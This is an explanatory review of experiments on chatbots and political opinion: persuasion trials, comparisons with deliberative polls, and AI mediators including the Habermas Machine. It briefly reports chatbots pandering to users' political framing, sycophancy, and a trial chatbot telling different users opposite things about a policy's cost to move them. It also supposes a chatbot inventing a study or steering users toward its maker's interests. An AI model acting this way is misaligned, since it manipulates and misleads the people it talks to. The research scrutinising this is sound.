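Most people probably use chatbots to support what they already think. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study in Singapore, compared chatbots that support people's views with ones that challenge them. In the study, 83 students talked with a chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot either always disagreed with the student, always agreed or gave both sides. Each student then discussed the same question with a member of the research team, who disagreed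 at first and gradually moved toward consensus.

After the conversation, 59% of people with the opposing chatbot had changed their answer, compared with 31% of those with the balanced one and 33% of those whose chatbot agreed with everything they said. An agreeing chatbot gives people no obvious reason to switch, so many of the changes in all three groups may have come from loosely held opinions. The researchers also counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change, so the figures measure how often people gave a different kind of answer, not whether the group came closer together.

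The agreeing chatbot did better in the later conversation with a person, where its users expressed agreement in 49% of the rounds, compared with 39% for users of the balanced chatbot and 31% for users of the opposing one. They also trusted their chatbot more than users of the opposing chatbot trusted theirs. The opposing chatbot may have made people more willing to change their minds but less accommodating to the next person who disagreed with them. The study had fewer than 30 students in each group and covered only one topic, so these results do little more than justify a larger study.

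### How long the effects last

Only some of these researchers contacted participants again.

| What the chatbot did | People | Comparison | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the midpoint on Ukraine | 811 | Chatbot that reinforced their views | Less extreme, smaller partisan gap | Still less extreme after about a month |
| Argued for the midpoint on immigration | 838 | Human persuader or printed arguments | Less extreme, but no advantage for the chatbot | Not measured |
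| Argued against their most extreme view | 508 and 527 | Chat about firefighters | Less extreme, with warmer feelings if it listened | Not measured |
| Varied its party and stance | 1,983 | Agreeing chatbot from their own party | Lower affective polarization, no change in positions | Nearly all effects gone after at least four weeks |
| Represented the other party | 3,960 in five studies | Nonpolitical chat or game in one study | Warmer feelings, fewer misperceptions | Effects partly faded |
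| Argued with people who defended or opposed their own view | 527 | Essay, 58 people | Larger shift when people defended their own view | Hostility had rebounded after two weeks |
| Opposed, supported or balanced their view | 83 | Balanced chatbot | More changed answers with opposition | Not measured |

The only lasting change in positions was in the Ukraine trial. Changes in feelings and in perceptions of the parties faded more. In the experiment that varied the chatbot's party, the only effect that lasted was that people who had talked with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them still thought their party was further from their position. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, participants were asked in the second session about opponents on a new issue, so hostility toward opponents on the first issue may not have fully returned. People's new views also didn't spread to three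 other issues they hadn't discussed.

Changes in position may last longer than changes in feeling because they rest on something people learned. In Walter's immigration trial, people moved further toward the midpoint if they said they had learned something new or saw familiar information differently, especially if they trusted the source. Enjoying the conversation made no difference once these factors were taken into account. But people who had changed their minds may also have been more likely to say they had learned something, and one trial on Ukraine is weak evidence that changes in position generally last longer.

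### Did people just give the expected answer?

Participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Walter argues that this was unlikely, partly because people couldn't tell whether changing their mind or resisting persuasion was the desirable response. This is hard to accept, because the chatbot told them that 4 was the best answer, so someone who wanted to be agreeable knew which number to pick.

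The follow-up survey is a much better defence, because people have little reason to please a chatbot when they don't realise that anyone is asking about it. Walter sent the survey from a different account, with a new layout and unrelated questions, so that people wouldn't connect it with the first study. About 70% of participants answered it, 29 days later on average, and those who had talked to the arguing chatbot were still less extreme.

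Kim and colleagues rely on their experiment's design to guard against participants trying to please the researchers. All participants talked about politics with a chatbot, so no group had an obviously special task. To produce the results by trying to please, participants would have had to guess which combination of party and opinion the researchers expected to work. This makes differences between the groups harder to attribute to a wish to please, but the effects had mostly vanished by the disguised follow-up. Kim and colleagues accept that they can't tell a brief real change from a reaction to the setting, and they treat their immediate results as an upper limit on lasting change.

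### Does it help to tailor the argument?

In the immigration trial, the chatbot changed people's positions no more than the printed list did, even though people felt it addressed their concerns better than the list or a human did, and enjoyed it more. The usual argument for a chatbot is that it can respond to each person's own concerns, while a leaflet is the same for everyone.

Other experiments had similar results. Argyle and colleagues found that interactive chatbots did little better than a generic message, and that messages customised to the recipient had no clear advantage either. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), chatbots disputed claims of fraud in the 2020 election with Republicans who believed them. Tailoring the argument to a person's values worked no better than tailoring it to the information behind the claim.

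The chatbot in the immigration trial may also have argued too much. A typical chatbot conversation contained five arguments, compared with three in a typical human one. Among the chatbot conversations, people moved about 0.1 points less toward the middle for each additional argument. Walter suggests that the extra arguments added little new information. The chatbot may also have made more arguments to stubborn people, who would have moved less anyway.

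The town could therefore probably get much of the effect by printing a leaflet with the best arguments for and against cameras. A chatbot might still reach residents who would never read a leaflet, but the trial can't show this because Walter paid people to take part whichever method they received.

### Is the middle a better place to be?

When a chatbot argues for the midpoint and the researcher then measures distance from the midpoint, any successful persuasion counts as a reduction in polarization. Much the same happens when a chatbot argues for the other side, since someone who starts at one end and is persuaded at all moves inward. The trials show that chatbots can shift some people's opinions, but distance from the midpoint doesn't measure whether the new opinions are better.

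Chatbots can use the same techniques to change voters' support for candidates. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, a think tank's summary of recent research, describes an experiment in which a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale in about six minutes.

Walter's prompt aimed to move people toward the middle by giving the chatbot different arguments to use with each side. For people who wanted less support for Ukraine, the arguments included "We don't pay all that much", citing 0.35% of GDP. For people who wanted more support, they included "We pay a lot", citing $175 billion. Walter had the arguments fact-checked, and both figures may be accurate. But two friends who compared their conversations would find that the same chatbot had told one of them the cost was small and the other that it was large. They might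 reasonably conclude that it was designed to change their positions rather than help them understand the issue.

The midpoint also depends on who writes the scale. On Ukraine, the midpoint was the existing policy, so the chatbot in effect defended the status quo. In the town, the status quo is at one end of the scale because there are no cameras yet. If the council had used a scale from no cameras to cameras on every street and footpath, the midpoint would be a different policy, and might be one that was at the extreme end of the original scale.

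The midpoint is a defensible target. In an earlier version of the paper, Walter calls it a "debatable design choice" but points out that the current level of support was the most popular answer before the screening. Aiming for it also requires both sides to compromise, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which side is right. When a group has to settle on a number, such as a budget, people who have moved towards the midpoint may find it easier to agree. And most participants kept their original answer, so the chatbot hardly stopped them from disagreeing.

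This defence works best when both sides have legitimate interests and a compromise would give each something. Hruschka and Appel exclude cases where one side holds racist, sexist or homophobic views, because moving a persecuted minority halfway toward its persecutors is not a worthwhile goal. They also note that a struggle for equal rights can increase polarization while advancing democracy.

A compromise on the scale may also miss what people care about. The home worker objects to any log of who drives where, and the parent wants every child to be able to cross safely. Cameras on half the streets would still log where people drive, and many children would still face dangerous crossings. Both residents might prefer speed humps, but no answer from 1 to 7 represents speed humps, and a chatbot designed to move both residents to 4 would not need to mention them. A council that used such a chatbot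 could measure a drop in polarization and still choose a policy that disappoints both residents.

### Correcting false beliefs is a different task

Chatbots have done well at correcting false beliefs, which can make them look like a general remedy for disagreement. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans. Fact-checking conversations left them less confident in their claims about election fraud than either a comparison conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. The strongest believers changed the most. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar success.

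In these cases the chatbot has evidence that the belief is false, so researchers can aim for the truth instead of the middle of a scale. If some people falsely believe that an election was stolen, only they have to change their minds. The conversation succeeds if they move toward the truth, even if the two sides remain as far apart on policy as before.

Correcting a mistaken belief can narrow a policy dispute that depends on it, but often the dispute depends on something else. For example, correcting people's estimates of the immigrant population barely changed their attitudes toward immigration. Someone who stops believing that fraud decided the 2020 election may still want strict identity checks at polling stations, because they care more about preventing any fraud than about making voting easy.

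Chatbots can affect attitudes that involve values. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested a long, emotional chatbot conversation that encouraged people to take another person's perspective. Among 1,108 Americans, it reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations compared with a conversation about smartphones, and it increased support for pro-immigration policies. However, persuading people in one direction does not necessarily narrow the partisan gap.

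The home worker in the town might believe that the council plans to sell the camera records to insurers. If the law forbids this, a chatbot could show him the relevant clause. He would probably accept that he was wrong, but he would still not want the council to know when he leaves the house.

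## Ordinary chatbot conversations compared with deliberative polls

When people discuss politics with a chatbot in daily life, they mostly use a general-purpose assistant that has not been instructed to moderate their views. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) studied conversations of this kind. People can change their minds because they have learned something or because they have been misled, so to judge the changes they found, the researchers compared them with changes on the same questions in four earlier deliberative polls.

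### What happened in the four polls

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, helped to run all four.

| Poll | Americans who deliberated | Format | Proposals reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | A weekend in Dallas with human moderators | 9 on taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy, 2021 | 962 | Video groups with an automated moderator | 12 on emissions and energy |
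| America in One Room: Democratic Reform, 2023 | 582 | Video groups with an automated moderator | 8 on voting |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | Video groups with an automated moderator | 36 on how AI chatbots should behave |

The Dallas participants discussed 47 proposals in mixed groups of about 13, while a comparison group of 844 people only answered the surveys. On 26 of the proposals, most Democrats and most Republicans began on opposite sides, and at least 15% of each party chose opposite ends of the 0-to-10 scale. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the parties' averages moved closer on 22 of these 26, and that 20 of those shifts were significant relative to the comparison group. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals, which were less divisive.

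The parties could move closer together even when both shifted in the same direction. On a proposal to admit fewer refugees, average Republican support fell from 7.05 to 4.72 and Democratic support from 3.30 to 2.39. Republicans moved further, so the gap shrank from 3.75 to 2.33. Each party's supporters also warmed toward the other party by 13 or 14 points out of 100, while the comparison group hardly changed.

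People don't seem to need a human moderator or a shared room to change their views. The automated moderator in the 2021 poll managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members to talk and let each group decide when to move on. According to *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, Republican support for many climate proposals rose from around 35% to at least 55%. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform* (2023) reports a similar rise, from 35% to 58%, in Republican support for restoring the vote to people with felony convictions. But Republicans remained much less supportive of ranked choice voting than Democrats.

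The fourth poll, which Meta organised with Stanford, was about chatbots themselves. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found that Americans' average support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell from 5.11 to 4.15. Support for allowing this when users are informed and can delete their history rose from 6.98 to 7.50.

### Ten minutes with a general-purpose model

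Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online and gave each one of 12 topics, such as tax reform. Participants rated the topic's proposals from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. About three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel as a control group.

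In the policy conversations, the researchers' only instruction to the models was not to reveal their name or maker. But they gave participants an editable opening message, which said that the user wanted to explore their own views and wanted the chatbot as a discussion partner. This message may have made the models more even-handed, or more deferential, than they would be with someone who simply asks whether a wealth tax is a good idea.

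The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of people said afterwards that the chatbot had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction, and some of that movement is the random variation that occurs when people retake a survey.

### Averages moved as in the polls, but people did not converge

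For each of the 65 proposals, the researchers compared the change in average opinion after the chats with the change in the original poll. The two changes were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), and also within each party. The association was not significant in the travel group (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that talking about the topic was responsible for it. But the travel group was only about a third as large as the other group, so its averages were noisier and a similar association would have been harder to detect.

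Disagreement did not follow the polls.

| | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | Shifted on many proposals | Shifted in directions that correlated with the polls |
| Standard deviation | Fell by 0.13 | Rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals |
| Partisan gap | Fell by 0.31 | Rose by 0.03 |

The standard deviation rose significantly from before to after (p < 0.01), but the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that discussing policy with a chatbot increases disagreement.

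Hewitt and colleagues did not preregister the partisan analysis, so it also deserves some caution. Still, the chats are unlikely to have narrowed the gap as much as the polls did. The rise of 0.03 has a p-value of 0.71, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.08 if the test was conventional. A true fall of 0.31 would be very unlikely to produce that result.

Average opinion can move as it would in a deliberative poll without people's views getting closer together. Suppose the six people from the earlier example rate the camera law from 0 to 10, and their average support rises by one point after either a deliberative poll or a round of private chats.

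| | Party A | Party B | Average | Partisan gap | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 6 | 3.11 |
| After a poll | 3, 4, 5 | 7, 8, 9 | 6 | 4 | 2.16 |
| After private chats | 1, 3, 5 | 8, 9, 10 | 6 | 6 | 3.27 |

In the poll, only the law's opponents change their views. In the chats, both parties move up by one point on average, so the gap between them stays the same. One opponent doesn't move while another moves two points, which leaves party A more divided than before. Something similar may have happened in the experiment. If the overall spread grew while the gap between the parties stayed the same, most of the growth must have come from differences within the parties or among independents.

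There was no significant overall difference between the six models in how they affected people's views, even though people rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling or enjoyable than the others on most measures. But only about 40 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences.

### Why might private chats fail to bring people together?

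Nobody has tested this directly, so the explanations are hypotheses.

One difference is that the chatbot users had no opponent. Fishkin and colleagues argue that people reason more accurately when they expect to justify their views to others and think those views will matter. Participants in the Dallas poll had to explain their positions to a dozen people, some of whom disagreed, while a chatbot user can close the window without justifying anything. Adding a simulated opponent may not be enough. When Kim and colleagues gave people a chatbot that disagreed with them, the participants' positions did not become significantly less extreme.

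The chats also lacked the shared briefing and experts of a deliberative poll. If two people ask a chatbot about a wealth tax, one may learn about inequality and the other about the difficulty of valuing assets. But a shared briefing alone probably wouldn't bring their views closer. When researchers studied the parts of earlier deliberative polls separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

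Each person may also steer a private conversation toward what they already care about, and the chatbot may follow. *AI Pandering* describes a pattern of chatbots adopting the political framing of the people they talk to. In the town, the home worker might ask how long the council could keep the records, and the parent might ask how many accidents cameras prevent. Both could get accurate answers and end up with better reasons for the positions they already held.

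Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as an explanation, but their analysis doesn't confirm it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a sycophantic chatbot still brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. But the experiment wasn't limited to policy questions, so party loyalty may have mattered less.

Finally, the chatbot conversations lasted ten minutes, while the polls lasted a weekend. People may need longer to take an opposing argument seriously than to learn a new fact, though time alone can't easily explain why average opinion moved in the same direction as in the polls while the parties stayed apart. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some people a chatbot with the poll's briefing, some a chatbot without it, and some an equally long discussion with a person from the other party.

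### The case for polls as a standard of influence

People disagree about where opinion ought to go, which makes it hard to test whether a chatbot's influence is legitimate. If a chatbot wins people over to a wealth tax, supporters of the tax won't mind, but opponents will call the chatbot biased. Hewitt and colleagues propose judging the influence by a process that both sides might accept. They argue that people can agree on a fair way to reconsider a wealth tax even if they can't agree on the tax.

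Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt think a deliberative poll is a good candidate for comparison with chatbot conversations, for three reasons. It isn't associated with either party. Participants hear facts and objections they would otherwise miss, so their new views reflect some learning. And they change their minds, if at all, mainly because they recognise reasons they endorse. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* states the underlying assumption that opinion changes in deliberative polls come primarily from good influences such as information, reflection and discussion. If so, a chatbot that moves people in a similar way gives less cause for concern, and one that moves them in the opposite direction deserves scrutiny.

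Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls doesn't establish which similarities matter. The chatbots resembled the polls in the direction of average change but differed in their effect on disagreement. Hewitt and colleagues emphasise the first result and conclude that the chatbots' effects are broadly desirable. Someone who values deliberative polls because they bring opponents closer could conclude from the same data that the chatbots failed.

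### Objections to the standard

Between 2019 and 2023, the polls recruited samples meant to represent the public or registered voters, while the chatbot experiment used members of an online panel and models from 2025. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues on which the facts had changed too much, but the facts about chatbots may have changed just as fast. In October 2023, about 60% of the American participants in the Meta forum had used ChatGPT or something similar, so people two years later were likely to start with more experience of chatbots. Each proposal was also tested in only one poll, and another random sample might have changed its views differently.

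A chatbot can match the result of a public meeting through a very different process. Suppose a meeting raises support for the cameras by one point because residents hear a good explanation of how the council will protect the records. A chatbot could produce the same increase by inventing a study about accidents. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of accuracy and fairness.

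The polls are also open to dispute, because someone has to choose the briefing materials and experts, and no choice is completely neutral. In the 2019 poll, average opinion moved left on four of the five issue areas and right on the fifth, the economy. The leftward shifts might make a conservative suspicious of the materials. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but that is little evidence that the briefings were neutral.

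Most people invited to these events do not attend. For the American part of the Meta forum, a polling company interviewed 4,082 people, of whom 1,357 were interested. The organisers invited 968 of them, and 393 took part. Statistical weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for participants' greater willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots.

The changes may not last either. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the Dallas participants again about ten months later. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), the participants' average position on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, then rose to 4.01 by the later survey. When the participants were compared with people who hadn't deliberated, the long-term effect on policy views seemed to disappear. The researchers reply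 that people running a public consultation need to know what participants think while the arguments are fresh. This is reasonable for a consultation, but it is less clear why a chatbot's influence should be judged by opinions that people later abandon.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a more basic problem. Most of the public never takes part and may disagree with the participants' conclusions. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* answers that the results represent what everyone would think under good conditions. A chatbot user could still ask why a few hundred strangers' changes of opinion should determine how a company's software may influence the user's own opinions.

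These objections matter less if the benchmark is used to flag differences from poll results. Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to reproduce those results, partly because a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They suggest investigating large differences case by case, especially where the company behind the model would benefit. For example, participants in the Meta forum became warier of chatbots that use past conversations without telling anyone. If people became more supportive of the practice after discussing it with a company's chatbot, outsiders would have good reason to read the transcripts.

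## Chatbots that mediate between people

An AI mediator takes in the views of several people and writes messages or group statements meant to help them understand each other or agree. Some mediators help people who are already talking by suggesting how to word a message or raising arguments the group has missed. Others collect opinions from people who never talk to each other and draft a statement that all of them might accept.

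### Rewording messages about guns

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) paired Americans who wanted stricter gun laws with people who thought the laws were about right or already too strict. The 1,574 participants chatted by text in October 2022. In some randomly chosen conversations, one partner had a GPT-3 assistant.

The assistant stepped in when its user tried to send a message longer than four words, and again on every other turn. It offered three rewordings. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. All three were meant to preserve the user's position, and the user could send one of them, edit it or send the original. If the parent in the town had typed "You care more about your privacy than about children", the assistant might have suggested a message that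 still supported cameras, such as "I can see you don't want the council tracking you, but I worry about my children crossing that road."

Users accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions, and the people they were talking to benefited most. When the assistant made at least one suggestion, these partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected than people in unassisted conversations did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, a willingness to hear political opponents out and let them argue for their views. After four suggestions, that difference was about 6 points. The users did not think the conversation had gone better, but their reciprocity rose about as much as their partners' did.

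The 6-point figure is less certain than the others because only 44% of participants were in conversations that ran to full length. Argyle and colleagues compared full-length conversations with and without suggestions, which is fair only if the suggestions didn't affect who stayed to the end. Their checks support that assumption.

The assistant had no detectable effect on participants' views about gun regulation, and so none on issue polarization. The researchers had predicted and wanted this result. They argue that people benefit from feeling understood even if they still disagree, and that an AI which changed people's minds mid-conversation would be pushing somebody's agenda. The experiment did not measure affective polarization, because its questions were about people who disagree on guns, not supporters of the other party. When the researchers contacted participants again nearly three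 months later, they found no lasting effects.

The partners may have felt understood only because a model made the users' messages sound understanding. Röttger and colleagues found that AI rewriting can make people seem more extreme than they are, and here it could have made users seem more attentive than they were. The rise in the users' own reciprocity suggests that the change was not only in how they came across, but nobody tested whether users could state their partner's argument any better.

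### Does the finding hold up?

Two of the later experiments fit the same pattern, though they used different designs and so are not direct replications. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen, 2025) used a language model to vary how political messages were written, then looked at how people in the United States and Britain replied. Messages with better justification, a better tone and more willingness to compromise made a high-quality reply roughly 1.6 to 2 times as likely. They also made people more open to other viewpoints but did not change their political attitudes.

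In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) asked whether better wording affects whom people choose to talk to. Their 711 American participants discussed a divisive topic in small chat rooms over four three-minute rounds and could change rooms during the session. Some received suggested messages based only on their own stance, while others received suggestions that also took account of the rest of the room's views. The rooms became significantly more mixed when suggestions reflected the room's views, even though many participants used few or none of them. When suggestions reflected only the participant's own stance, people were about as sorted by opinion at the end as at the start.

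In a supplementary experiment in May 2026, the researchers told people to communicate in this way but gave them no suggestions, and found no detectable effect on sorting. They conclude that the AI's help contributed to the result. That is reasonable, but failing to detect an effect in a later experiment is weaker evidence than a direct comparison would be. Mixed rooms are also not the same as agreement, since the parent and the home worker might stay in the same room all evening without changing their views.

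### A bot that raises missing arguments

Polite conversation doesn't help much if important arguments never come up. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) describes a bot that raises missing arguments and tests it in two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people in Britain. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether health care should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, the bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments compiled from a survey of 66 experts. It then picked a missing argument at random and posted it with the words "Have you considered" and a short explanation.

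The table shows how many different arguments the human members of each group mentioned.

| How the bot appeared | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Ordinary participant | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Moderator | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Participant labelled as AI | – | 16.4 |
| Moderator labelled as AI | – | 16.6 |

In the second experiment, the number of arguments per person rose significantly only when the bot appeared as a moderator. Telling people it was an AI made no significant difference.

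The gain is smaller than it may look. The bot contributed three arguments to each discussion, and the groups mentioned between 0.8 and 2 more arguments than groups without it. The count excluded the bot's messages but included people's replies to them, so the whole gain could have come from participants discussing what the bot had just posted. A language model counted the arguments, and two of the researchers agreed with it in 80% of the cases they checked. Still, the bot is useful if it gets a group to discuss an argument they would have overlooked, even if the argument came from the bot.

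The bot did not lead quieter members to say more. In the second experiment, people in every group with a bot felt they had less chance to take part, and in three of the four versions they thought the discussion was less representative of different views. Vuk and colleagues suspect that ten minutes was too short for interruptions that were often barely relevant to the discussion. They also chose a topic on which many people are open to persuasion, so the bot might work less well on a topic such as gun laws.

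Someone also has to write the list, and they could easily overlook the carer's patients. If the town drew its list from interviews with residents, the bot could raise her concern at meetings she can't attend.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, goes further and writes a position for the whole group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The machine acts as a caucus mediator, dealing with each person privately and then making a proposal to all of them.

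A group of about five people considers a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes writing a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons. A language model called Chinchilla, which the researchers trained further on highly rated group statements, reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements.

A second, smaller model, called the reward model, then predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts. The researchers trained it on rankings from earlier participants. It gives a draft a score for each person, and the difference between two scores corresponds to a probability:

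probability that a person prefers draft A to draft B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the home worker's predicted scores are 2 for one draft and 1 for another, the model estimates a 73% chance that he prefers the first. Sorting the drafts by score gives his predicted ranking.

The software combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the options two at a time. Suppose there are only three drafts. One proposes cameras on every street, another proposes cameras only near schools with no fines for shift workers, and the third proposes speed humps instead. The reward model predicts these rankings:

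| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Every street | Near schools | Humps |
| Parent's neighbour | Every street | Near schools | Humps |
| Home worker | Humps | Near schools | Every street |
| Carer | Humps | Near schools | Every street |
| Night worker | Near schools | Humps | Every street |

Three of the five residents prefer "near schools" to "every street", and three prefer it to "humps", so it beats each rival head to head and wins. If only first choices counted, it would come last with one vote.

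The rule also handles near-duplicates, which a language model easily produces. If the model wrote two versions of the "every street" draft and the parent and the neighbour each ranked a different one first, "humps" would win a count of first choices with two votes, against one for each of the other three drafts. Under the Schulze method, "near schools" still wins because it beats both versions in pairwise comparisons.

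Sometimes no draft beats all the others. Nine people might prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method then compares chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the smallest number of winning votes in it. The chain from A to B to C has a strength of 6, which is more than the 5 votes for C over A. A's direct win over B, with 7 votes, is also stronger than the chain from B to C to A, which has a strength of 5, so A wins.

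The machine does all of this internally within seconds. It repeats the process to produce several statements, which the participants then rank themselves, and the same rule determines the winner. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the group ranks again. Everyone then chooses between the first winner and the winning revision. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

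### Why it counts rankings and not strength of feeling

In 2022, Michiel Bakker and others at DeepMind described an earlier version that combined predictions of how much each person would like a statement. According to a later assessment of the machine by Tessler and colleagues, the team tried several ways of combining the predictions, from weighting everyone's score equally to considering only the person expected to like the statement least.

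The rule for choosing a statement can determine which one is chosen. Suppose four of five residents would rate one statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it 1, while another statement would get four 5s and a 4. The first has the higher average (5.8 against 4.8), but the second is better for whoever is least satisfied.

Both methods assume that one person's 5 means the same as another's. They also reward exaggeration, since a resident who claims to find every compromise unbearable gains influence over the result. Rankings avoid these problems by ignoring intensity. In this example, the first statement would win four to one, however much the fifth resident hated it.

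The later assessment credits this election step with most of the machine's success at producing statements that groups endorse. Training the small reward model on real rankings also helped, because it made the model better at predicting people's preferences than a much larger general-purpose model. Current general-purpose models might predict them equally well.

### Better than an amateur mediator

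Tessler and colleagues ran seven experiments in Britain with a total of 5,734 participants. In one, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to be the human mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and could earn a generous bonus when the group preferred their statements. The other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

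The machine's lead was modest, and the people it was compared with were not professionals. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements got better ratings. People still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less reflective of the writer's own opinion. But the panel found no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

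The critiques seem to have helped. In three further sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured it merely because they had just put work into it, so in another experiment people wrote critiques and then ranked statements that the machine had written with and without those critiques. They ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

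### How far the groups moved

Tessler and colleagues measured convergence by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. In a group of five, a four-to-one split scores 80 − 20 = 60 points and a three-to-two split scores 20, so moving one person from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points. The average score rose by about 8 points after deliberation, which is equivalent to roughly one such move for every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

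People might have converged just from reading each other's opinions. To test this, the researchers recruited another 372 people who rated each other's opinions but never saw a group statement. Their agreement did not change, and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the statements had an effect, although it would have been better to randomly assign people to one procedure or the other within a single experiment.

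The evidence that the statements have to come from an AI is weaker. When people preferred the human mediator's statement to the machine's, they converged by a similar amount. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a town with a few groups and a capable mediator may not need the software. The machine's advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds and can work with many groups without fatigue.

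Participants said their view moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and didn't change in 60%. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph did. They may have learned from the others or just liked the writing, as people did when they preferred an AI's version of their own opinion in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues.

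### What happens to the minority

A group statement might win broad approval by favoring the majority. The researchers tested this with embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a sequence of numbers. For each question, they drew a line from a statement of pure disagreement to one of pure agreement, and found where each opinion and group statement fell along it. They then worked out which blend of majority and minority opinions best matched the group statement.

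On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 in the revised one. If opponents of the cameras average 0.2 on the line and supporters, the majority, average 0.8, the first statement would sit at about 0.63 and the revision at 0.58. The minority's critiques evidently moved the text toward their view.

This measures which way a statement leans, not whose reasons it includes. A draft could lean slightly against the cameras because of the night worker's complaint about fines and never mention patients. The lean of the statements also doesn't show how people's own views changed. Those moved the other way, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved toward the majority because they had seen more statements on its side, so repetition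 is an unlikely cause. They can't rule out that some people in the minority gave way once they realised they were outnumbered.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online panel, so the researchers also recruited 200 people representative of the British population through the Sortition Foundation, which runs citizens' assemblies. They met online for an hour a week for three weeks in spring 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups rose about as much as it had before. On five of the questions, opinion across the assembly also shifted in one direction.

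| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Evidence for the shifts on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero was weaker than for the other two. Views on Brexit did not change.

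Tessler and colleagues tested whether a political slant in the machine could explain the shifts. Groups that saw more statements in favour of a position were not significantly more likely to move toward it. But this test compares groups, so it could miss a slant that all the statements shared, such as better arguments for one side. The table also compares the same people before and after, without a group that only took the surveys, and the assembly left out the expert testimony that normally takes up much of such an event. The assembly shows that a representative group can use the machine, but it is weaker evidence of what a real assembly would have concluded.

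### Trust in a neutral machine

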